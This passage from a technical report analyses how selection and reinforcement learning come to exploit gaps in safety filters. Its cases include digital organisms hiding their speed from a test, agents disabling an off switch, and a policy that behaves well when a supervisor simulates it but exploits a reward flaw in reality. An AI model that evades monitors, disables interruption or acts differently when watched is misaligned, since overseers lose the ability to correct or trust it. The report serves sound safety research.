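The same collection describes a case where selection defeated a filter twice. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, evolve when mutations are very frequent. His organisms could perform tasks that made their code run faster, which let them replicate faster. He wanted to separate this benefit from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to hold replication speed constant.

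He did this with a screening test. After every mutation, the system paused and timed how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the others in the population, so replication rates should never have improved.

Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate at all in the test, but replicated quickly in the normal environment.

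Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one, so that no input could reveal which environment an organism was in. This helped but did not stop the rise. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication at random. One that did a task half of the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster in the normal environment. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so an organism needed to pass only once to enter the population and start copying itself.

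Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured replication rates in the environment where the organisms were evolving, whereas both versions of the test had measured only a sample of behaviour in a separate environment.

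In the terms used here, the test was the filter, and its gap was the set of organisms that were slow in the test but fast outside it. The reward was copies in the next generation, and only organisms that passed the test received it. Mutation supplied the variants, and no part of the system calculated how changes to an organism's code would affect the test result. The evidence is a researcher's recollection, without run counts or measurements, from a collection of cases chosen for being surprising. It establishes that selection can produce organisms that evade a filter, and then organisms that evade the repaired filter, but not how often that happens.

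### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes nothing inside the policy. It draws *n* outputs for the same situation, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *g* be the probability that a single output falls in the filter's gap, and suppose that gap outputs, once through the filter, outscore everything else. The winner is then a gap output unless all *n* draws miss the gap. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *g*, so

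*P*(winner is a gap output) = 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ

With *g* = 1%, this is 15% at *n* = 16, 47% at *n* = 64 and 92% at *n* = 256. For small values it is roughly *n* × *g*, so if the policy hits a gap once in a million draws, best-of-*n* would still select a sample from that gap only about 0.03% of the time at *n* = 256.

Whether selection favours the gap depends on the scores. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show that, when outputs have distinct scores, an output wins with probability *F*ⁿ − *f*ⁿ, where *F* is the chance that one draw scores no higher than it, and *f* is the chance that one draw scores strictly lower. In the three-output example, A wins with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.10ⁿ and C with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is the formula above. If C earned 0.4 instead of 1, it could win only when none of the draws was A, and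 its probability of winning would be 0.11ⁿ − 0.10ⁿ. Selection would then work against the gap, because that probability is 0.2% at *n* = 2 and falls quickly as *n* grows.

The result also depends on whether the filter acts before or after the choice. So far it has acted before, giving blocked outputs a score of 0. Suppose instead that the scorer ignores the filter and gives both forbidden outputs a 1, the system picks a winner at random among the top scores, and the filter then checks that winner. At *n* = 16, the winner is B 77% of the time, which the filter blocks, and C 7.7% of the time, which gets through. Closing the gap would not change which output wins, so by the definition used here there is no optimisation pressure on the filter. C's share of wins still rises from 1% because the scorer gives all forbidden outputs a high score, but it can never exceed 9.1%, C's share of the forbidden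 outputs, whereas it approaches 100% as *n* grows if the filter acts first.

People often measure how strongly best-of-*n* optimises by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy. This is the average, over winning outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each one's probability. Many papers give its value as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better one's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is so improbable that the *n* draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is often true of long texts but not of short answers.

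| *n* | Chance that C wins | Upper bound on divergence | Actual divergence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.84 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.17 | 1.55 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.55 | 3.99 |

The divergence can stay small even when selection greatly increases exploitation of a rare gap. At *n* = 16 the selected outputs are still close to the base policy by this measure, but C has become fifteen times as common. The measure averages over all outputs, and because C started at 1%, even a fifteenfold increase adds little to the average.

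### Softer selection

Several papers from 2025 study a gentler version, in which the system chooses among the *n* candidates at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power (score/*λ*). Lowering *λ* moves the choice from nearly uniform to almost always the top-scoring candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as *n* grows, the distribution of the chosen candidate approaches the base probabilities multiplied by the same exponential factor and rescaled to add up to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the relative shortfall in average score from this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*.

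For the three outputs, this caps C's share. With *λ* = 0.25, the share approaches 7.6% as the system draws more candidates, whereas under plain best-of-n it would approach 100%. With *λ* = 0.1, the cap is 62%. Softening therefore limits the pressure but does not remove it, since closing the gap would reduce C's share at *λ* = 0.25 to about 0.15%.

The softer version is better overall only in some cases. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that it outperforms plain best-of-n under some conditions when the score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want and selection has pushed it too far. A later section covers measurements of this effect with reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a suitable *λ* softens the "winner's curse", in which the top-scoring candidate tends to win because of an error in the score. It also looks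 for a hacking threshold, the amount of selection beyond which the true reward starts to fall, but its guarantee that such a threshold exists does not extend to the soft version. Finding the threshold in its simulations requires the true reward, and an engineer who could compute that for every output could recognise C and would not need a threshold.

### Selection and training on the winners

Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, so C's rate returns to 1% if an operator goes back to drawing one output at a time. The search alone can still turn up a great deal, as Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings in which a language model reads a set of rules and proposes a strategy for scoring well under them. In 32 of these, the rules come from real regulations with the later amendments removed, and the researchers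 test how many of the loopholes closed by those amendments the model finds again. The other settings contain loopholes that the researchers planted, half of them in fictional worlds.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, weights unchanged | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search over strategies, weights unchanged | 53% | 52% | 59% |
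| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning led clearly only on the real regulations. These percentages count a loophole as found if any strategy exploited it, so they don't measure how often a final answer would use it. The same language model ran the simulations and judged which strategies matched which loopholes, though its judgements agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 checked pairs. It also rated the evolutionary search's strategies on the real regulations as much less feasible than the others, so that method's 53% probably overstates its performance.

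Developers often also train the policy on the winners. Beirami and colleagues mention Llama 2, a language model whose developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs, and a line of research on training models to reproduce best-of-n in a single draw. This training changes the weights, so the effect accumulates over rounds. Suppose that after each round the policy imitates the winners perfectly, so that its new rate of gap outputs equals theirs. A round at *n* = 4 turns *g* into 1 − (1 − *g*)⁴, and the next round starts from there. Over four rounds, the share of gap outputs rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92%. These match the figures for *n* = 4, 16, 64 and 256, because after *k* rounds the chance of missing the gap is (1 − *g*) raised to the power 4ᵏ, where *g* is the starting rate. After four rounds, a single draw from the trained policy is as likely to be a gap output as the best of 256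 draws from the original policy.

In real training, the policy imitates the winners imperfectly. If each round moved it only halfway towards them, C's share would be about 2%, 6%, 14% and 30% after the first four rounds, and would pass half in the fifth. Chance can also delay the process. With 100 situations and four draws each, a gap output with a base rate of 0.01% has a 96% chance of not turning up in a given round, and the policy can't learn to imitate it until it does.

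The training step is ordinary supervised learning, in which the policy learns to assign a higher probability to a set of example outputs. The loss contains no reward and no filter. In the earlier example of a checker with a faulty penalty, a stop-gradient did protect the checker under supervised learning, but the correct answers there came from outside. Here the filter helps determine which outputs become the correct answers, so its mistakes are in the data before training begins. At the start of a round, the average supervised gradient is a score-function estimate in which each output's "reward" is its probability of winning divided by its base probability. At *n* = 4, this reward is 3.9 for C, 1.08 for A and 0.001 for B.

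How fast a gap spreads depends on what the selection rewards. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with a method called RFT, which draws four attempts per problem, discards the failures and trains on the rest with a supervised update. An attempt earns 1 if it is well-formed and ends in the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The check tests intermediate steps only for form, so an attempt that breaks the task's rules along the way can still pass.

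With a pass-or-fail score like this, C gains nothing on A if both always pass. Discarding B raises C's share from 1% to 1.1%, where it stays. But on hard problems, honest attempts often fail. If they pass 20% of the time and attempts that use the gap always pass, the odds that an attempt uses the gap rise fivefold each round, and a 1% share becomes 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. Use of the gap therefore spreads fastest on the problems where honest attempts fail most often.

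## Which learning algorithms adapt to a filter and which ignore it

The methods described so far learn from the total reward earned after filtering, so a gap in the filter that earns reward affects them all. Another large family of algorithms estimates the value of each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Some of these algorithms provably ignore a filter, meaning that they converge on the policy they would have learned without it. This does not provide the protection that a stop-gradient lacks, because the proofs rely on a condition that an ordinary filter violates, and because a policy that ignores a filter can still exploit its gaps.

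### Interruptions

The first results were about off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it gets no reward. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

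Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions during training do not stop it from choosing the actions that would be best without further interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the learner's policy that replaces its chosen action with another. A filter that replaces actions does the same thing.

Whether a learner has this property depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After every step it moves the relevant entry towards

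reward + *γ* × (highest value in the next state)

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action that the system actually takes next. If an operator overrides that action, the low value of the override enters Sarsa's estimate. The highest value in the table does not depend on what the operator does, so Q-learning's estimate is unaffected.

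Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, one state gives a steady reward of 0.9 per step and another gives 1, but in the second state the operator sometimes forces an action that earns 0. With *γ* = 0.5, staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Moving to the second is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which draws the next action from the learner's own policy even if the operator overrode it.

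### Proposed and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis from interruptions to filters in general. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor *γ*. They add a function *P*ₐ(*a* | *π*, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the policy is *π*, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

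The system learns a proposed policy *π*(*a* | *s*), and *P*ₐ converts it into the executed policy. If the proposed policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and a filter replaces B with A, the executed probabilities are 0.99, 0 and 0.01.

*P*ₐ takes the whole policy as an input, so it can represent more than a check on a single action. For example, it can describe a supervisor who tests how the policy would behave in another situation, or reads a network's internal activations, before letting the policy proceed.

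### Three kinds of objective

Without a filter, the main objectives in reinforcement learning all lead to the same policy. Langlois and Everitt show that adding a filter makes these objectives lead to different policies.

**Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, whatever the filter does. A policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the environment with the filter in place (their Proposition 1). This follows directly from the definitions. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms have this objective.

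**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires values that satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* *E*[ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. The policy then picks the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*). *P*ₐ does not appear in these equations, which are the same as those for the environment without a filter. Proposition 2 therefore says that their solution is the optimal policy for the unfiltered environment.

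**Policy value** replaces the maximum with an average over the next action, as Sarsa does. With a filter, this average has two versions. The virtual version draws *a*′ from the proposed policy, which again gives the equations of the unfiltered environment, so by Proposition 3 the solution is the optimal unfiltered policy. The empirical version draws *a*′ from the executed policy. By Proposition 4, the resulting values are the true values of the executed policy, including the filter's effect on every later step. But *Q*(*s*, *a*) is still the value of *executing* *a*, and the learner picks its current action as though the filter will let it through.

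The empirical version may have no solution. Suppose action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns to the same state, with *γ* = 0.9. The filter replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses another action, action 3 is worth more than action 1, so the learner should always choose action 3. Once it does, action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the learner should switch to action 1.

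Langlois and Everitt use these results to distinguish two ways an algorithm can get around a filter. An algorithm has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid being modified at the current step, for instance by choosing actions that do not trigger the filter or looking harmless to a supervisor. It has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that lead to states where the filter interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch.

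| Objective | Example | Policy incentive | State incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |
| Policy value, virtual | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Policy value, empirical | Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |

They read these incentives off causal diagrams, a method that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues question in *Discovering Agents* (2022). One diagram can fit two systems with different incentives, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if nothing apart from the decision rule adapts to changes elsewhere in the system. A filter that engineers keep retraining on the policy's latest outputs would break that condition. This does not affect the four propositions, which come from the equations. Kenton and colleagues propose checking instead whether the decision rule changes when one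 part of the system works differently and the learner can adapt to the change. For a filter, this check is close to the comparison that defines optimisation pressure, but it applies to the finished policy instead of a single update.

### What the algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The system first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the system enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the system to abort, which earns −3. The supervisor therefore misses a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

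Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
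| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Completing the task honestly would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started out completing it honestly because of how the program broke ties, then moved to a policy that the supervisor caught almost every time. Empirical Sarsa took the supervisor into account when choosing where to work, but not when choosing what to do there. Only the evolution strategy found the gap, although it needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite earning less, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

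The other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for testing safety. In Off-Switch, the path to a goal worth 50 crosses a cell where the system has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends. A button off the path disables this interruption. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment, with a direct route of 8 steps and a detour to the button of 12, for rewards of 42 and 38. But a system that skips the button and gets stuck loses 100, so the direct route averages −29, even though the designers want the system to leave the button alone.

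In Whisky-Gold, the system can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on its way to gold worth 50. If it picks up the flask, a random action then replaces its chosen one 90% of the time, so it struggles to reach the gold. Here the designers want the system to take this modification into account and avoid the flask. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid in which the random actions tend to lead away from the gold.

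| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

(The learning curves cover 15 runs per algorithm, although the paper's appendix gives the number as 10. Individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies in Off-Switch, probably because of the fixed learning rate.)

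No algorithm did well on both tests, because a system has to ignore modifications to leave the off switch alone but anticipate them to avoid the whisky. The equations don't distinguish modifications that are legitimate oversight from those that are damage.

Leike and colleagues had attributed a similar pattern to the difference between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about a different one. In their experiments, an off-policy algorithm called Rainbow ignored interruptions and drank the whisky, a version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update avoided the whisky, and an on-policy policy-gradient method called A2C disabled the off switch. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like off-policy Q-learning, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, both on-policy, behave differently from each other in Simulation-Oversight.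 Langlois and Everitt conclude that the deciding factor is the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit.

Small implementation choices can change that objective. Leike and colleagues had to switch off a standard feature of Rainbow that sums the rewards from several consecutive steps before using the value table. With three-step sums, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the sums included the consequences of the random actions. So an engineer can't assume that a system ignores modifications just because it uses a form of Q-learning.

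### Why Q-learning can still exploit a gap

Q-learning is appealing because it ignores filters. If the final policy does not depend on the filter, it seems that a gap in the filter cannot affect the policy either.

The convergence theorem, however, requires every action to be executed infinitely often in every state. Proposing an action is not enough, because the table entry for an action changes only when that action is executed. If a filter always blocks B, B is never executed and the theorem does not apply.

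In the three-output example, suppose the values of A, B and C all start at 0 and the learner updates the value of whatever takes effect. A's value becomes 0.5. When the system proposes B, the filter blocks it and the learner records that nothing took effect, so B's value stays at 0. When the system proposes C, the filter lets it through and C's value becomes 1, so the system then prefers C.

This can happen quickly. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning divides each adjustment by the number of times the action has been executed, so the first C to get through sets its value to 1. The system also chooses at random 10% of the time. If it otherwise proposes A, it would try C once every 30 steps on average, and would prefer C once one got through. There is no long quiet phase like the one in the policy-gradient example. If the filter also blocked C, its value would stay at 0 and the system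 would settle on A.

The outcome changes if B's value starts above 1. The system then proposes B at nearly every step, the filter blocks it every time, and no experience ever corrects the estimate. The gap goes mostly unused, but only because the system earns almost nothing. (With a neural network in place of a table, updates for A and C would also shift the estimate for B. The theorem covers only tables.)

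The two-step example shows that an absolute filter can bring back the state incentive that Q-learning is supposed to lack. Q-learning ignores the difference between the strict and lax situations only if the strict filter sometimes lets C through. With values starting at 0 and no discounting, an absolute filter keeps C's value at 0 in the strict situation, while C's value becomes 1 in the lax one. The learner therefore estimates a total of 1.0 for the strict route and 1.3 for the lax one, and chooses the lax route. If the strict filter instead lets C through once in a hundred attempts, C's value there also becomes 1, the strict route's estimated total rises to 1.5, and the learner chooses the strict route, even though the filter there blocks C 99% of the time.

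Orseau and Armstrong knew about this problem and built the leak into their definition. An interruption takes effect with a probability that must approach 1 slowly enough for the learner to keep exploring. One workable schedule is 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the off switch would work only 93% of the time after a million steps, whereas engineers who install a safety filter usually want it to block every time. In Simulation-Oversight, the leak came from random exploration, which led the supervisor to see something other than an exploit in about one check in 15.

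Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee that the system will avoid forbidden outputs. Suppose the filter in the three-output example occasionally lets B through, and B earns 1 when it does. B's value then also converges to 1, and the system proposes forbidden outputs just as it would without a filter. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the designers want a policy that ignores interruptions. But people often add a filter because the reward does not penalise everything they want to prevent, and then the policy that is best without the filter is the one they were trying to avoid.

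In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, the system loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is absent, and it can tell whether the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the long way round in both cases. Rainbow and A2C both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The gap here is in a penalty rather than a filter, but Rainbow exploited it even though it had ignored the off switch.

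### Which action the learner records

All of this assumes that the learner records the executed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the filter becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning converges on the best policy for the filtered environment, including any gaps in the filter. In Leike and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow ignored interruptions only after they changed the program to record the action that the interruption had forced ("up") instead of the one Rainbow had proposed ("left"). For the whisky, Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the proposed action instead of the random one that replaced it, so that Q-learning learns that drinking leads to poor results and avoids the flask. This works only if the modification depends on the state and the proposed action, and not on the policy as a whole.

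In the three-output example, the learner is rewarded for exploiting the filter's gap whether it records proposed or executed actions. C passes through the filter unchanged, so both records show that C earned 1. The choice of record affects only B's value, which falls to 0 or stays at 0 when the learner records proposals, and never changes when it records executions.

The same reasoning applies to policy gradients, where the score-function estimator derived earlier uses the *proposed* action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes recording the executed action instead, and notes that this suits off-policy learning better because the policy did not draw that action. A policy-gradient update that uses the executed action generally no longer follows the gradient of the filtered reward.

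Now suppose the filter replaces B with A, so that proposing B earns 0.5. With the same probabilities as before, the average reward is 0.505, and the average logit gradients are as follows.

| Output | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.00445 | +0.04555 |
| B | −0.0005 | −0.0505 |
| C | +0.00495 | +0.00495 |

Recording the executed action credits A instead of B, because every blocked B now counts as a successful A. The system therefore learns to propose what the filter would have substituted. C's gradient is the same in both columns, as it would be for any output that the filter passes unchanged and never uses as a replacement.

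The optimisation pressure on C is about twice as large when the learner records the executed action instead of the proposed one. If the filter also replaced C with A, recording proposals would give C a gradient of 0, because every output would get a reward of 0.5. Recording executions would give it −0.005, because A would get the credit for every blocked C. The gap therefore adds 0.00495 to C's gradient when the learner records proposals and 0.00995 when it records executions. C eventually takes over in both cases, because the two updates become identical once B has almost disappeared.

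*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. The filter doesn't intervene on C, so C gets no penalty. With a penalty of 1, a proposal of B earns −0.5 and the average reward drops to 0.405. C's reward is then further above average, so its gradient rises from 0.00495 to 0.00595.

These calculations assume that the filter examines only the proposed output. If it also depends on the policy's probabilities, changing the weights changes what happens to a given output, and the score-function estimator misses part of the gradient. Langlois and Everitt tested this with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 and a filter that favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. Their evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55 by giving most of its probability to the worst action. Q-learning and both versions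 of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

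## Experiments with exact safety filters in control tasks

An exact filter has no gaps relative to its specification, so by the definition used here it is never under optimisation pressure. It can still show how a policy adapts to a filter. Many exact filters in robotics are differentiable, so researchers can train one policy with the gradient passing through the filter and another with that gradient blocked. If adaptation depended on the gradient, the second policy would not adapt to the filter.

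### Projection onto a safe set

A common filter of this kind, closest-point projection, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Actions in control tasks are usually lists of numbers, such as the thrusts of a drone's motors, so "nearest" has its ordinary geometric meaning. For a proposed action *a* in state *s*, the filter executes

*F*(*s*, *a*) = the safe action *e* that minimises ‖*e* − *a*‖²

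The filter replaces each proposed action with the nearest safe one, so an action that is already safe passes unchanged. An action counts as safe only if the system can still avoid every later violation after taking it, which rules out accelerating towards a wall if that would leave too little room to brake. Engineers usually choose a convex safe set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, because this guarantees a single nearest action.

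*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy with such a filter. The first treats the projection as part of the environment. The learner sees only what happens after each proposal and never differentiates the projection, so this is in effect training with a stop-gradient on the filter. The second treats the projection as the last layer of the policy, so training can backpropagate through it.

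Their Theorem 1 shows that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. Either way, a state leads to a proposed action, the projection turns it into the executed action, and that leads to a reward and a new state. The two methods differ only in whether they treat the projection as part of the policy or part of the environment. A policy in the first setting can reproduce any safe policy from the second by proposing the same safe actions, which the projection leaves unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives a related proof that a policy can train without information about the filter and still reach, in the limit, the performance of one trained to account for the safety constraints. But both results concern optimal policies, which learners seldom find when actions are continuous.

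### Identical updates with and without the filter's gradient

Lemma 1 of Markgraf and colleagues is more useful here because it covers every update during training. It applies to policies that draw their actions at random and learn through generalised advantage estimation, a standard way of making policy-gradient updates less noisy. A critic *V*(*s*) estimates the total future reward from each state, and after each step the learner calculates how much better things went than the critic expected:

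*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

In the score-function estimator, the method replaces the total reward with a sum of the current and later values of *δ*, giving later values less weight.

The action does not appear in this formula. The reward *r* and the next state *s*′ follow from the executed action, so they are the same whichever way we classify the filter. The other factor in the update, the derivative of the log-probability, is also the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows why by deriving the correct gradient for a projected policy. Projection moves many proposals onto the boundary of the safe set, so probability concentrates there and the executed action has no ordinary density to differentiate. The paper proves that the learner can instead use the log-probability of the *proposed* action, together with the advantage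 of the executed one. The resulting gradient does not include the derivative of the projection.

If both methods start from the same weights and draw the same random numbers, differentiating through the filter therefore gives the same update as a stop-gradient at every step, so the stop-gradient has nothing to remove. This cancellation would also hold for a projection onto a set that wrongly included some forbidden actions.

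### Where the gradient really is zero

The two methods differ for a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in a given state. Training typically uses a critic *Q*, which estimates the value of each action, and shifts the policy's proposal in the direction that increases *Q*. A projection can reduce this training signal to zero.

Suppose an action is a single number and every action up to 1 is safe. The reward is −*e*², where *e* is the executed action, so the best action is 0. The policy currently proposes 2, so the filter executes 1 and the reward is −1. Proposals of 1.5 or 3 would also have earned −1, because the filter turns them into the same action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

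If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposals. An accurate critic gives every proposal above 1 the same value, so its slope at 2 is zero. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates executed actions, and its slope at 1 is −2, which correctly indicates that a smaller action would be better. But the chain rule multiplies this slope by the slope of the projection at 2, which is zero. Either way, the policy stays at 2 and never reaches the best action.

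When an action has several dimensions, the gradient disappears in only some directions. The Jacobian of the projection, a table of how each part of the executed action responds to each part of the proposal, is rank-deficient because it loses the directions that point straight out of the safe set. Gros and colleagues derive its exact form and show that leaving out the Jacobian generally gives a deterministic policy the wrong gradient. At a flat boundary, a policy can still learn to move along the boundary. At a corner where two boundaries meet, a two-dimensional action has no direction left, and in an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, a policy got stuck at such a corner.

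A stochastic policy leaves the flat region. If the policy in the example draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, about 16% of them fall below 1 and pass through the filter unchanged. The rewards for these proposals differ, and the gradient with respect to the mean is about −0.15, which moves the policy towards the safe set.

The zero gradient applies only to differences between blocked proposals that lead to the same executed action. An action that passes the filter keeps its own reward. Suppose the filter has a gap between 3 and 3.5, and proposals there earn 1 instead of −1. For the random policy, the gap adds about +0.22 to the gradient of the mean. This outweighs the −0.15, so the policy moves towards the gap. A deterministic policy with a perfect critic would stay at 2 and not reach the gap, but only because the zero gradient would prevent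 it from learning anything.

### What happened when researchers blocked the gradient

Markgraf and colleagues tested both methods with two algorithms. TD3 trains a deterministic policy with a critic that estimates the value of actions, and A2C trains a policy that samples its actions, with a critic that estimates the value of states. The four tasks were to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), steer a simple robot around obstacles, and run a building's battery and heat pump. They did 7 training runs per setting and evaluated them on 10 random seeds. The table gives the average return (total reward per episode) for the versions without penalties. Values closer to zero are better.

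| Task | TD3, gradient blocked | TD3, gradient through the filter | A2C, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −177.1 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −66.1 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −19.5 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −14.1 |

The two A2C versions had the same returns and the same number of filter interventions to the last reported digit, as Lemma 1 predicts. With TD3, passing the gradient through the filter helped slightly on the pendulum and hurt on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge. It also made training 3 to 12 times slower.

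TD3 with a blocked gradient is a working example of a policy following a critic's slope, an idea Xu and colleagues had supported only with theory. In principle, action aliasing should make that slope vanish outside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that this does less damage in practice because a learned critic is imperfect and so not completely flat. The derivative of the projection, however, is computed exactly, so its zeros always affect the update.

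Two other experiments compare training with a filter against adding the filter only afterwards. *FAITH* (2026) uses PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with a learned filter. Removing the filter from the training environment lowered returns because PPO no longer adapted to it. Training a new policy behind a finished, frozen filter worked about as well as training the policy and filter together. Freezing the filter kept training from changing its weights, as a stop-gradient would, but the policy still adapted to it.

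The second experiment, in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight. Its filter predicts the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that still lets the drone reach a safe state. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a policy that followed the path perfectly would have triggered the filter. Policies trained without the filter or any penalty had an average return of 222 out of a possible 250, but this fell to 200 once the researchers added the filter. Policies trained with the filter in place reached 214.

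Part of that improvement may have come from two other changes, a penalty for triggering the filter and a rule that every episode begins in a safe state. The best policy trained without the filter was penalised for violating the constraints and reached a return of 210. On a real drone, with five flights per controller, the corresponding returns were 264 for ordinary training, 312 with the penalty for violations, and 316 for training with the filter. The advantage over a well-chosen penalty is small, but training with the filter also reduced the share of simulated training steps that broke a constraint from 83% to 0.2%.

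### Penalties for triggering the filter

The usual remedy for action aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, typically *w* times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the one-dimensional example with *w* = 1, the penalty is 1 for proposing 2 and 4 for proposing 3. The slope of the reward at 2 becomes −2 instead of 0, so gradient ascent can move even a deterministic policy back to the safe set.

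The penalty sometimes makes a large difference. In the pendulum task, Markgraf and colleagues found that a penalty with *w* = 0.5 improved A2C's return from −177 to −25 and reduced the average number of interventions from 170 to less than one. But at *w* = 2, the return fell back to −156. For TD3 on the quadrotor, a penalty with *w* = 2 reduced interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return from −49 to −43.

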